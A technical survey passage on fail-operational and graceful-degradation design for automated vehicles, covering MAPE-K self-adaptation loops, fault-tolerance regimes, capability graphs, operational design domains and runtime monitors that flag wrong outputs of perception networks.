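# Fail-Operational and Graceful-Degradation Architectures for AI Models: Detecting Loss of Competence and Handing Back Control

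## How self-adaptive vehicles watch themselves and fall back

A fail-operational machine keeps doing its full job after a part of it has failed. Graceful degradation is a more modest aim, in which the machine loses some speed or some functions in a planned way so that one failure does not disable everything at once. Both practices come from safety engineering, and both matter a great deal for automated vehicles, which cannot simply switch off at motorway speed. An automated vehicle also has to detect its own failures and select a response while it is moving, which human operators did for older machines. Engineers call such a system self-adaptive, meaning that it changes its behaviour or structure at runtime in response to changes in itself or its surroundings.

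Much of the software in these vehicles now consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned model can produce wrong outputs even when nothing in it has broken. It is an open question whether a safety design for broken parts also works for a part that is intact but produces wrong outputs, and the question applies to language models and software agents as well as cars.

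A perception network, the learned model that turns camera images into a list of the objects around the car, can miss a pedestrian without giving any sign of a problem, and the car drives on. Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again towards the side of the road, because its software had classed the collision as a side impact, and it dragged her some 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned. A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified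 nor tracked them. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributed the problem to the car's response, because after certain collisions it might pull over when it should stay where it was.

The car failed to detect the pedestrian it was dragging, but it did detect a slipping wheel, which cut the dragging short. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left front wheel began to spin at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved at less than 8 mph. The wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Investigators estimated that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

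### The MAPE-K loop

The usual pattern for a self-adaptive system comes from corporate computing. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning of a software complexity crisis. Companies were running systems with tens of millions of lines of code, and even skilled staff struggled to install, tune and repair them. Its proposed remedy was autonomic computing, which IBM's Paul Horn had presented earlier that year. Horn named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

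*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described an architecture in which a managed element, such as a printer, a database or a whole application, does the ordinary work and an autonomic manager is attached to it. In a continuous loop, the manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, so the loop is called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge). More recent work, such as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), keeps the same division but calls the two parts the managed system and the managing system.

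Suppose a car's rear radar stops sending data on a motorway. The Monitor step collects time-stamped messages from every sensor, and the radar's messages no longer arrive. The Analyse step checks this against the knowledge store, which contains a rule that a lane change requires a view to the rear. The car can therefore still follow its lane, but it can no longer change lanes safely. The Plan step looks for an option without a lane change, such as staying behind the lorry in front. The Execute step passes the restriction to the driving software, and the knowledge store records the lost radar so that the next round of the loop starts with that information.

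Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, wrote the result of such a loop in set notation. Let A_env be the actions that the surroundings permit, and A_int the actions that the vehicle's own condition permits. The admissible actions are those in both sets:

A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

A car in the next lane removes a lane change from A_env, while the failed radar removes it from A_int whether or not that lane is empty. How much the loss matters depends on the trip. In one example, a car that cannot sense what is behind it has to go straight over a crossing, and the defect hardly affects it.

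Designers differ on where to put the manager. IBM's version kept it separate from the element it managed, which makes the manager easier to develop and verify. The small camera-guided vehicle in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) runs the loop inside its ordinary control cycle, because a separate manager would be too slow on its cheap processor.

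### Self-perception, and who does the watching

The loop depends on the quality of the information that enters it. Nolte and colleagues call the process by which a system generates knowledge about its own internal state self-perception. The raw data can come from internal sensors, which measure quantities such as wheel speed or motor current, or from outward-facing sensors. For example, a dim camera image may mean either a dark street or a dirty lens. To tell these apart, the system needs explicit models of its own shape, dynamics and capabilities, with a measure of current performance for each capability.

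System-level monitoring goes further than ordinary diagnosis, which checks single components and returns a yes or a no. It has to infer how losing a component affects the driving. The layers of a vehicle also have to be monitored together. Schlatow, Möstl and colleagues warned in *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems* that separate mechanisms for the driving function, the computing platform and security could produce conflicting decisions, some of them catastrophic.

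In an ordinary car, the driver does most of the monitoring, noticing a strange noise or a pull in the steering and slowing down. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system may steer and brake, but a person supervises it all the time. Nolte and colleagues stress that from Level 3 upwards, the system must monitor its own performance as well as drive. At Level 3, a person still has to take over on request, but at Level 4 the designers cannot count on a driver as a fallback.

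A manufacturer could try to avoid most self-monitoring by duplicating all hardware, software, sensors and actuators. The vehicle would use a majority vote to switch out any copy that failed, and would never need to change how it drives. Nolte and colleagues think this design is unlikely because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors. They also point out that even a car with no broken parts would have to monitor whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in, including roads, weather and times of day. An ODD is an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one by listing assumptions, some of which may be false. The vehicle therefore has to estimate how close it is to a boundary that is itself uncertain.

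### Four outcomes of a fault

Once the loop has found a fault, engineers need terms for how well the system copes with it, but for a long time they used those terms inconsistently. Some authors called a system fail-operational if it kept its full function, and others if it kept just enough to reach a safe stop. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed these usages in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and proposed definitions that do not overlap.

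They begin with the safe state, a state in which the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They write *f* for a fault combination, meaning one or more distinct faults present at the same time, and define the system's operability *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides the function;
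- *o(f)* = −1 in every other case.

The value 1 does not indicate how well the system still works, so they compare the available performance under the fault, *p_a(f)*, with the nominal performance, *p_nom*, the performance expected without faults.

| Regime | Operability | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 | *p_a(f)* ≥ *p_nom* | A second steering motor supplies all the torque the car needs |
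| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 | *p_a(f)* < *p_nom* | An engine's "limp home" mode allows the trip to go on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | Function stopped | The car halts in a place where its presence is an acceptable risk |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | Does not matter | The car loses its steering at speed |

Each label describes a system under a particular combination of faults. A car may be fail-operational when a motor fails but fail-unsafe when a motor and a power supply both fail. Calling a whole vehicle fail-operational is a claim about every combination covered, so a single exception makes it false. Twenty distinct faults can combine in more than a million ways. The car industry often assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which keeps the list manageable but leaves combinations of two or more faults unexamined.

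The taxonomy's main worked example is a steer-by-wire system, in which no mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. An electronic control unit calculates the torque needed to reach the desired steering angle and divides it between two motors, A and B, which push the same steering rack. When motor A has a fault, a built-in mechanism forces it into a torque-free state, so that it neither steers nor blocks the steering. Motor A has then stopped working and is in a defined condition, so *o* = 0 for that motor.

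The effect on the steering as a whole depends on motor B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car requires any torque from −10 to +10 units. If motor B alone can deliver −12 to +12, it covers the required range and the steering is fail-operational. If it can deliver only −6 to +6, the car still steers, but below nominal performance. The steering is then fail-degraded if 6 units are enough to drive safely, perhaps at a lower speed, and fail-unsafe (*o* = −1) if they are not. A failed motor that is fail-safe as a component can therefore leave the system in any of these three conditions. The steering can keep its full nominal performance after losing a motor because nominal performance is defined as what the car requires, and two healthy motors together can exceed that.

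### Stopping is not always safe

A whole vehicle usually gives up the driving function by stopping. When an automated vehicle can no longer drive itself, regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to reach a minimal risk condition such as standing still at the roadside. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly thirty reasons for starting this manoeuvre. They include a failed power supply, flash ice, and a driver who does not take over at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). One group of reasons covers events that the designers had not considered.

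Kröger and Brettin describe the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk available in the situation, which may still be a good deal of risk. A draft of ISO 21448 equated this condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept the two apart, and Stolte and colleagues agree with the latter. In their terms, a car that stops somewhere dangerous may have reached its minimal risk condition and still have an operability of −1. The manoeuvre to reach the condition can also be dangerous. The Cruise taxi was heading for a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

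### Why a dead motor is easier to detect than a missed pedestrian

The steering example assumes that something detects the fault in motor A. This is reasonable for a motor because engineers can list the fault before the car is built, and the fault is either present or absent. The fault can also be measured, because the motors report their angles and the control unit can compare the movement it commanded with the movement that followed. Wheel slip in the Cruise crash had the same properties.

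Stolte and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They treat faults as discrete and distinguishable, but acknowledge that this may not be practical in real complex systems. They also assume that the specification is sufficient, and they leave errors that arise without a fault to later work. Most errors of learned models are of this kind. Newer designs often start from a similar list of known failures. For example, the controller in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) monitors the vehicle's current situation and failure conditions that its designers identified beforehand.

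In IBM's original illustration, Kephart and Chess described an accounting system that installs five new software modules, finds faulty output in three of them within minutes and goes back to the old version. It finds the fault by regression testing, which means running the new software on cases where the right output is already known. A car can't test its perception network this way on an unfamiliar street, because it doesn't already know the right output. Yet *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Architectures for Automated Driving Systems* (Sorokos, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers recommend self-adaptation for cars partly because of the uncertainty of machine learning.

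Part of the difficulty lies in the data. A model's training distribution is, roughly, the kinds of scenes that the data collectors recorded, in the proportions in which they recorded them. An input that does not come from this distribution is out of distribution (OOD). The similar abbreviation ODD refers to a specification that engineers write down. Nobody has written down the limits of the training distribution, and an input can lie inside the ODD but still be out of distribution.

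Ordinary clothing may cause automatic braking to fail. Automotive Dive reported that in crosswalk tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, the automatic braking of a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow the cars for a pedestrian dummy with reflective strips. Such systems are meant to brake for pedestrians on crossings at night. The tests did not establish whether reflective clothing was rare in the training data or whether the reflections disturbed the sensors.

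A silent failure is a wrong output with no error signal and no drop in the model's reported confidence. A MAPE-K loop that relies on those signals misses it. The Monitor step collects normal readings and the Analyse step finds no deviation, so the Plan and Execute steps do not start even a well-designed minimal risk manoeuvre.

Engineers can name some causes of failure in advance but have trouble measuring them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that a driver must supervise, includes software to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the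 detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

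## Stating what the model is competent to do

Before engineers can detect a loss of competence, they must state what the vehicle is competent to do, in terms that its computers can measure while it drives. They usually draw a graph of the vehicle's capabilities and attach a measurement to each one. This method suits motors and brakes much better than it suits a perception network. For learned models, some researchers now define competence differently, by the inputs that a particular model gets right.

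### Capability graphs

Nolte and colleagues trace the idea to Markus Maurer, who argued that a vehicle needs a model of itself "in order to react responsibly". Andreas Reschka, at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, later arranged the vehicle's capabilities in graphs. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, use Reschka's two definitions. A skill is an activity the system must carry out to reach its goals, such as keeping to a lane. An ability is the quality of that activity, given the system's internal condition and the current situation. Engineers draw a skill graph while designing the vehicle, and it becomes an ability graph when live measurements fill it in. A 2015 paper from the same group swapped the two terms because of a translation error, and by 2020 the group was calling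 both skills and abilities "capabilities".

A capability graph is a directed acyclic graph in which each node is a capability and each arrow points from a capability to one it depends on. No chain of arrows returns to its starting point, so software can compute each node once, starting with the sensors and motors and working upwards.

The 2017 paper works through part of a graph for an unmanned vehicle that shields road workers on a motorway's hard shoulder. It drives at up to 10 km/h and steers by the left lane marking, with moving traffic on the other side. A hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals, one of which was to keep a safe distance from that marking. The engineers then turned the goal into a requirement for each capability it depends on:

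| Capability | Requirement to monitor |
|---|---|
| Follow the hard shoulder | The vehicle stays at least 0.28 m from the left marking |
| Control sideways motion | The steering controller overshoots by at most 0.28 m |
| Estimate where the marking is | The variance of the estimate stays within a set range |

In an invented example, the controller can overshoot by up to 0.15 m and the estimate of the marking's position can be wrong by up to 0.05 m. If the two errors add, the vehicle strays by at most 0.20 m, which is within the 0.28 m margin. Then dirt collects on the camera, and the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.20 m. The controller works as well as before, but the total is now 0.35 m, which exceeds the margin. The loss has passed up the graph from the camera to the capability of following the hard shoulder, and the vehicle has to stop. Its designers considered stopping acceptable in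 every scenario because the vehicle moves so slowly and in such a limited area.

Real graphs need more elaborate rules than addition. Nolte and colleagues weight each measurement when they combine it with others, because passing the numbers up unchanged would add little to the monitoring of higher nodes. They also record the inputs to each combined value, so that the software does not merge correlated measurements as if they were independent. They said that choosing the measurements and combining rules was still a research problem.

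Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, built a working monitor for a prototype vehicle with an electric motor at each wheel. Each node holds four probabilities, B₁ to B₄, that its quality is good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Experts wrote if-then rules for how the states of lower nodes determine the state of a higher one. The software turned these rules into a Bayesian network, which computes the probabilities for each node from those of the nodes it depends on. A single score then summarises the node:

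b = 0.5 + (B₁ + wB₂ − wB₃ − B₄) / 2

The weight w was 0.33. A node that is certain to be good scores 1, a node with all its probability on "probably good" scores 0.665, and a node that is certain to be bad scores 0.

The researchers replayed data recorded on the vehicle and added failures to it. Losing one motor lowered the score for accelerating from 90% to about 63%, and losing two lowered it to about 37%. The score for braking hardly changed. The researchers also made the position signal noisier, as can happen when buildings block satellite reception, and the score for estimating the vehicle's motion fell to about 37%. The experts had decided that driving at a set speed is only as good as the worst capability it needs. Its score was about 54% after one motor was lost, and 34% once the position signal had degraded as well. Schubert and colleagues suggest that a vehicle should not attempt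 a manoeuvre that scores below 50%. Under that rule, the vehicle could no longer drive at a set speed and could only stop, which does not require acceleration.

These rules hold for a single scenario on a straight one-way road. Experts must write a rule for every combination of a node's input states, so a node with three inputs needs 64 rules and a node with four needs 256. Schubert and colleagues consider this impractical for a large number of scenarios, and they warn against releasing a vehicle whose supervision rests on expert intuition. Engineers who draw graphs by hand also tend to apply changes to the ODD inconsistently. In *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (2021), Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed generating the graphs from a knowledge base. *How to Drive* (2024) reported that no graph of all the abilities needed on public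 roads was available.

### Shrinking the operational design domain

Losing a capability can also limit where a vehicle may drive. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that a vehicle store a representation of its operational design domain (ODD) in software and change it as parts degrade. The resulting restricted operational domain is the part of the ODD in which the vehicle can still drive safely.

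Colwell and colleagues designed an architecture in which health monitors report on the vehicle's parts, and a manager uses these reports to work out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within those restrictions. If it is not, a supervisor can change the operating mode, for example to an emergency manoeuvre.

A damaged sensor can shrink the domain. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v + v²/10 metres to stop. With sensors that reach 150 m ahead, it can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 123 km/h. If a failure cuts the reach to 50 m, the highest safe speed falls to about 64 km/h. The manager would then remove fast motorways from the domain, but the car could still drive through town.

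Colwell implemented the approach on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. In their 2020 survey, Nolte and colleagues noted that the design did not yet feed the monitoring results into the driving algorithms. The approach also depends on knowing what a damaged part can still do. Engineers can measure a sensor's range on a test track, but they have no comparable figure for the variety of pedestrians a network will recognise.

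### Faults and performance limitations

The car industry divides these problems between two standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety and defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, such as a broken radar. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a perception network with no defect has a performance limitation if it fails to recognise a man because he is carrying a mattress.

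The definitions of fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe from Stolte and colleagues assume that designers have fully considered the system's technological limitations. They therefore leave out errors caused by limitations the designers missed, although nobody can list all the images on which a network will be wrong. Stolte and colleagues also criticize the draft of ISO 21448 for referring to performance limitations without clearly defining performance.

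A capability graph can show every node as healthy despite a performance limitation. In the hard-shoulder example, a learned detector might mistake a strip of tar for the lane marking and estimate the strip's position with low variance. The controller would then follow the strip closely, and both the low variance and the close tracking would let the checks pass while the vehicle drifted towards traffic. Nolte and colleagues anticipated errors of this kind and called for a plausibility check to reject invalid markings and detect when the system had missed real ones, but this check needs some other evidence of where the marking is.

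*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams on a German research project chose performance indicators, which are measurable quantities that show how well part of a system works. In its example, which raises the same problem, a car could hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk after failing to detect them, so safety engineers might want the car to monitor its probability of missing a pedestrian. The car cannot measure this directly, because counting its misses would require information about the pedestrians it had not detected.

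The developers of the perception function may propose proxies for its competence. One is disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained for the same task. Another is how much a network's output varies when dropout randomly switches off parts of it. Time of day, weather and vehicle speed can also serve as proxies because they affect detection quality.

The same developers also propose indicators for known failures. They suggest a "heartbeat" signal, checked by redundant hardware, to show that a processor is still running, and a temperature reading to detect overheating. Their list of failures also includes glare from direct sunlight and a plastic bag over the lens. A thermometer measures overheating directly, but disagreement within an ensemble is only correlated with missed pedestrians, and all the networks can miss the same person. Schubert and colleagues do not specify what indicator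 value should count as misbehaviour.

Some proxies are further removed from correctness. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, tried to predict when the driver-assistance system in a modified Volvo XC90 would be fit to drive. They treated the system as a black box and compared 20 hours of driving data with the times when it reported itself available. Their initial conditions were a highway or rural road with a visible centre marking and at most light curves, and a route without roundabouts or turns from one road into another. They excluded city streets on their own judgement. These conditions help a driver by predicting when the system will be available. But the method counts the system as fit whenever it reports itself available, even if it is misreading the road.

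End-to-end driving models make the graph harder to use. Such a model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands, so it need not contain a separate module that outputs the position of a lane marking or a list of pedestrians. Schubert and colleagues say that these designs raise questions about the need for smaller functions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* maintains that an end-to-end model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. If so, the graph remains a good list of requirements, but its middle nodes no longer correspond to outputs that a monitor can read. Unless engineers add such outputs or examine the network's internal state, they can measure only its inputs and final output.

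### Three regions of input space

Competence can also be defined as a set of inputs, which avoids having to break the model into functions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines three regions in the space of all possible inputs, such as camera images. The operational design domain (ODD) contains the images that meet the designers' stated conditions. The training distribution contains images of the kind that the model learned from. The model scope contains the images on which this model is correct.

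The formal definition of model scope comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let X be the set of all inputs, f(x) the model's output for the input x, and Ω(x) the right answer. The scope of the model f is

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject every other.

The conditions a model is designed for and the conditions its training data covers may overlap only partly. For example, designers might intend a self-driving car for city streets in dry weather by day. Most of its training images might show such streets, but some might come from trips in snow.

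| In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network detects an adult on an ordinary crossing at noon |
| Yes | Yes | No | It misses an adult who resembles thousands in the training images |
| Yes | No | Yes | It detects a performer on stilts, although no training image shows one |
| Yes | No | No | It misses the man with the mattress |
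| No | Yes | Yes | It detects a pedestrian in snow |
| No | No | No | It misses a pedestrian in a sandstorm at night |

Missing the ordinary adult is an in-distribution error, while detecting the performer on stilts is generalisation. A monitor that rejected everything unlike the training data would accept the miss and reject the correct detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a finished model often misclassifies even some of the examples it was trained on.

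Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD, reasoning that developers generally collect data to match a specification. In their own experiment, the model had to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and the ODD limited the aircraft to a certain range of approach positions and angles. But only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were within that range, and the researchers removed the others before training the model.

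The edge of the training distribution is hard to locate. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. The photographs clearly moved away from the training data, but no step marks where they left its distribution. The model scope has a sharper edge because the classifier is either right or wrong about each photograph.

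Someone still has to decide what counts as a correct output. An object detector draws a box around each object. Evaluators compare it with the true box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Most applications accept a ratio of at least 0.5. Dario and colleagues required at least 0.7, and counted a whole image as wrong if it contained any false or missed detection. A box with a ratio of 0.6 would therefore put an image inside the model scope by the common standard but outside it by theirs.

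The right answer may be open to dispute. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, describe a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding, but people could disagree about whether a child on a scooter fits that description. Czarnecki and Salay warn that differing interpretations of a concept carry over into the labels on training and test images.

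A model scope is also specific to one trained model. If a manufacturer retrains its network and sends the new version to its cars, the written ODD can stay the same, but the new network will probably be wrong on a different set of images. A monitor that suited the old version may therefore not suit the new one.

The main difficulty with D_f is that computing it requires Ω(x), the right answer for x. Engineers have the right answers for a labelled test set, so if a network is correct on 9,800 of 10,000 test images, they know which 200 lie outside its scope. Images captured on the road have no labels. If a car had a component that always supplied the right answer, it would use that component to drive and wouldn't need the network. Dario and colleagues therefore call the definition "purely theoretical".

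Czarnecki and Salay recommend a practice from measurement engineering. The true value of a physical quantity is generally unknowable, so engineers state an uncertainty, the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. Safety requirements for perception could similarly limit uncertainty, for instance about whether a pedestrian is standing still, with limits that depend on the driving situation and the risk a wrong decision would cause. But an uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong. One reason they give is that scenes in operation may differ from those used in training.

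*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines a model's scope so that a monitor can check whether an input is in scope without knowing the right answer. An input is in scope if the model's internal representation of it contains the features that researchers have shown its predictions rely on. An image that lacks them is out of scope, even if it looks normal and the model's confidence is high. Being in scope does not guarantee a correct output, because the model can represent the right features and still calculate the wrong position from them.

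## Choosing the signals that reveal a wrong output

A car has no correct answers to check its model's outputs against, so it has to rely on signals that tend to accompany wrong outputs. A runtime monitor reads these signals and decides whether the car may use an output. Most monitors reduce the signals to one score and compare it with a threshold.

Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three categories. Monitors of operating conditions check whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, and monitors of the input distribution check whether an image resembles the training images. These first two kinds can run before the model does. Monitors of the model's own behaviour read what the model computes, either inside the network or at its output. Many methods published as "out-of-distribution detection" read the model's internal values, so Dario and colleagues count them as monitors of behaviour. An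 unusual internal value may come from an unfamiliar image or from an error in processing a familiar one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

### Operating conditions and image statistics

A monitor of operating conditions compares measurements with written limits. A car might check its speed, its position on a map and the reading of a rain sensor. Dario and colleagues set limits on six quantities for their runway detector. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and could roll by at most 10 degrees to either side. Satellite navigation could supply the aircraft's position, and inertial sensors could supply its attitude.

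Such a monitor needs only a few comparisons per image, and engineers can verify and certify its rules. But it needs a measurement for every condition. The runway detector's ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, which the monitor could not check because the dataset had no weather data. The monitor would also miss a blurred lens, because blur changes neither position nor attitude. It would not catch errors inside the ODD either, such as the failure to detect the man with the mattress.

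Image statistics can catch the blurred lens. Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each measurement over the training images and marked the extreme ends as out of bounds. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four measurements is out of bounds. If the limits cut off, for instance, 1% at each end, each check rejects 2% of ordinary training images, and the four together reject between 2% and 8%, depending on how much the sets of rejected images overlap.

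These statistics take little computation and require no access to the model. They respond to fog, sensor noise and overexposure, which change the look of a whole image, but not to unusual content, because a street with a performer on stilts can be as bright and colourful as any other street. Detecting new content requires a method that interprets the image, such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. None of these methods measures how well the monitored model performs, so they may reject a foggy image in which the model has found every pedestrian.

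### Scores from the model's output

The last layer of a classifier produces a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. It adds almost no computation because the classifier already produces it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a baseline for finding wrong answers and unfamiliar images. According to the same paper, the probability is misleading in isolation, since wrong answers can also have high values. It helps a monitor only to the extent that wrong answers usually score lower than right ones.

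Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the same logits differently. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training tends to lower the energy of the training examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The two scores are closely related, because the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. Softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. Two invented sets of logits show the effect:

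| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp (the energy with its sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 14.07 |

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probability stays the same while the log-sum-exp rises by 10. A monitor that requires a probability of at least 0.9 accepts both the original and the shifted output, while one that requires a log-sum-exp of at least 10 accepts only the shifted output.

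Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real data. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed it a photograph of a house number. The maximum softmax probability was 0.99 for the house number and 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but the energies were −7.11 and −11.19 respectively. They also tested both monitors on six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. On average, the softmax monitor wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy monitor 33%.

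These tests measured only how well a monitor recognised unfamiliar images. If a classifier labels an ordinary lorry as a bus, with logits (14, 11, 10), both monitors accept the wrong output.

A further problem with object detectors is that they attach a confidence score only to the objects they report, so a missed pedestrian may have no score at all. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) measured how much this matters for a detector that finds road users in lidar data, the distance measurements from a rotating laser. They flagged frames whose highest confidence score was low and tested whether this identified frames with a missed object.

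Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this happens because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. On a crowded street, a detector has more people to miss but also more to detect with high confidence.

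### Distance from familiar activations

Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called a feature vector, h(x). A monitor can compare this vector with those of the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The same deviation from the average produces a larger M in a direction in which the training images vary less. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a vector 3 units from the average has M = 9 if the deviation is along the first feature, but M = 1 if it is along the second.

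The formula assumes that the features of every class have the same bell-shaped spread. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that real features depart strongly from this. Feature vectors vary in length more than the assumption allows, and short ones get small distances even when the image is unfamiliar, so some unfamiliar images are mistaken for familiar ones. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection significantly.

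*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a method that makes no assumption about how the feature vectors are distributed. It stores the normalised feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from a new vector to its k-th closest neighbour. The method must keep these vectors and search them for every image, although approximate search takes only milliseconds even among billions of entries. A nearest-neighbour monitor scored 0.617 on the lidar task of Yatbaz and colleagues, which is better than confidence but still a weak signal.

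*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses ranges instead of distances. The method runs the training images through the network and collects a chosen layer's activations for the images that the network classified correctly. For each class, it groups similar activations into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges define a box. During operation, the monitor accepts the predicted class only if the new activations fall inside one of that class's boxes.

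In a toy example with two neurons, four training inputs of one class gave values from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. These ranges form a box, and the monitor would reject an input with values outside it, such as (0.40, 0.60). It would accept (0.31, 0.51), although none of the four training inputs lay in that corner of the box. The monitor stores only two numbers per neuron and compares each neuron's value with them. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false warnings, but the monitor then accepts more wrong outputs.

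Dario and colleagues adapted this method to their runway detector by checking the logits behind each detection. When the detector misses a runway, there is no detection whose logits can be checked. Distances and boxes also measure only how usual the model's internal values are, so they can miss an error on an ordinary image.

### Disagreement between models, moments and sensors

Another group of monitors computes an answer more than once. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared the two common ways of doing this on CIFAR-10. The ensemble monitor used five networks trained from different random starting points, and its score was the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. The dropout monitor ran a single network 20 times with dropout, and its score was the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures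 how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes.

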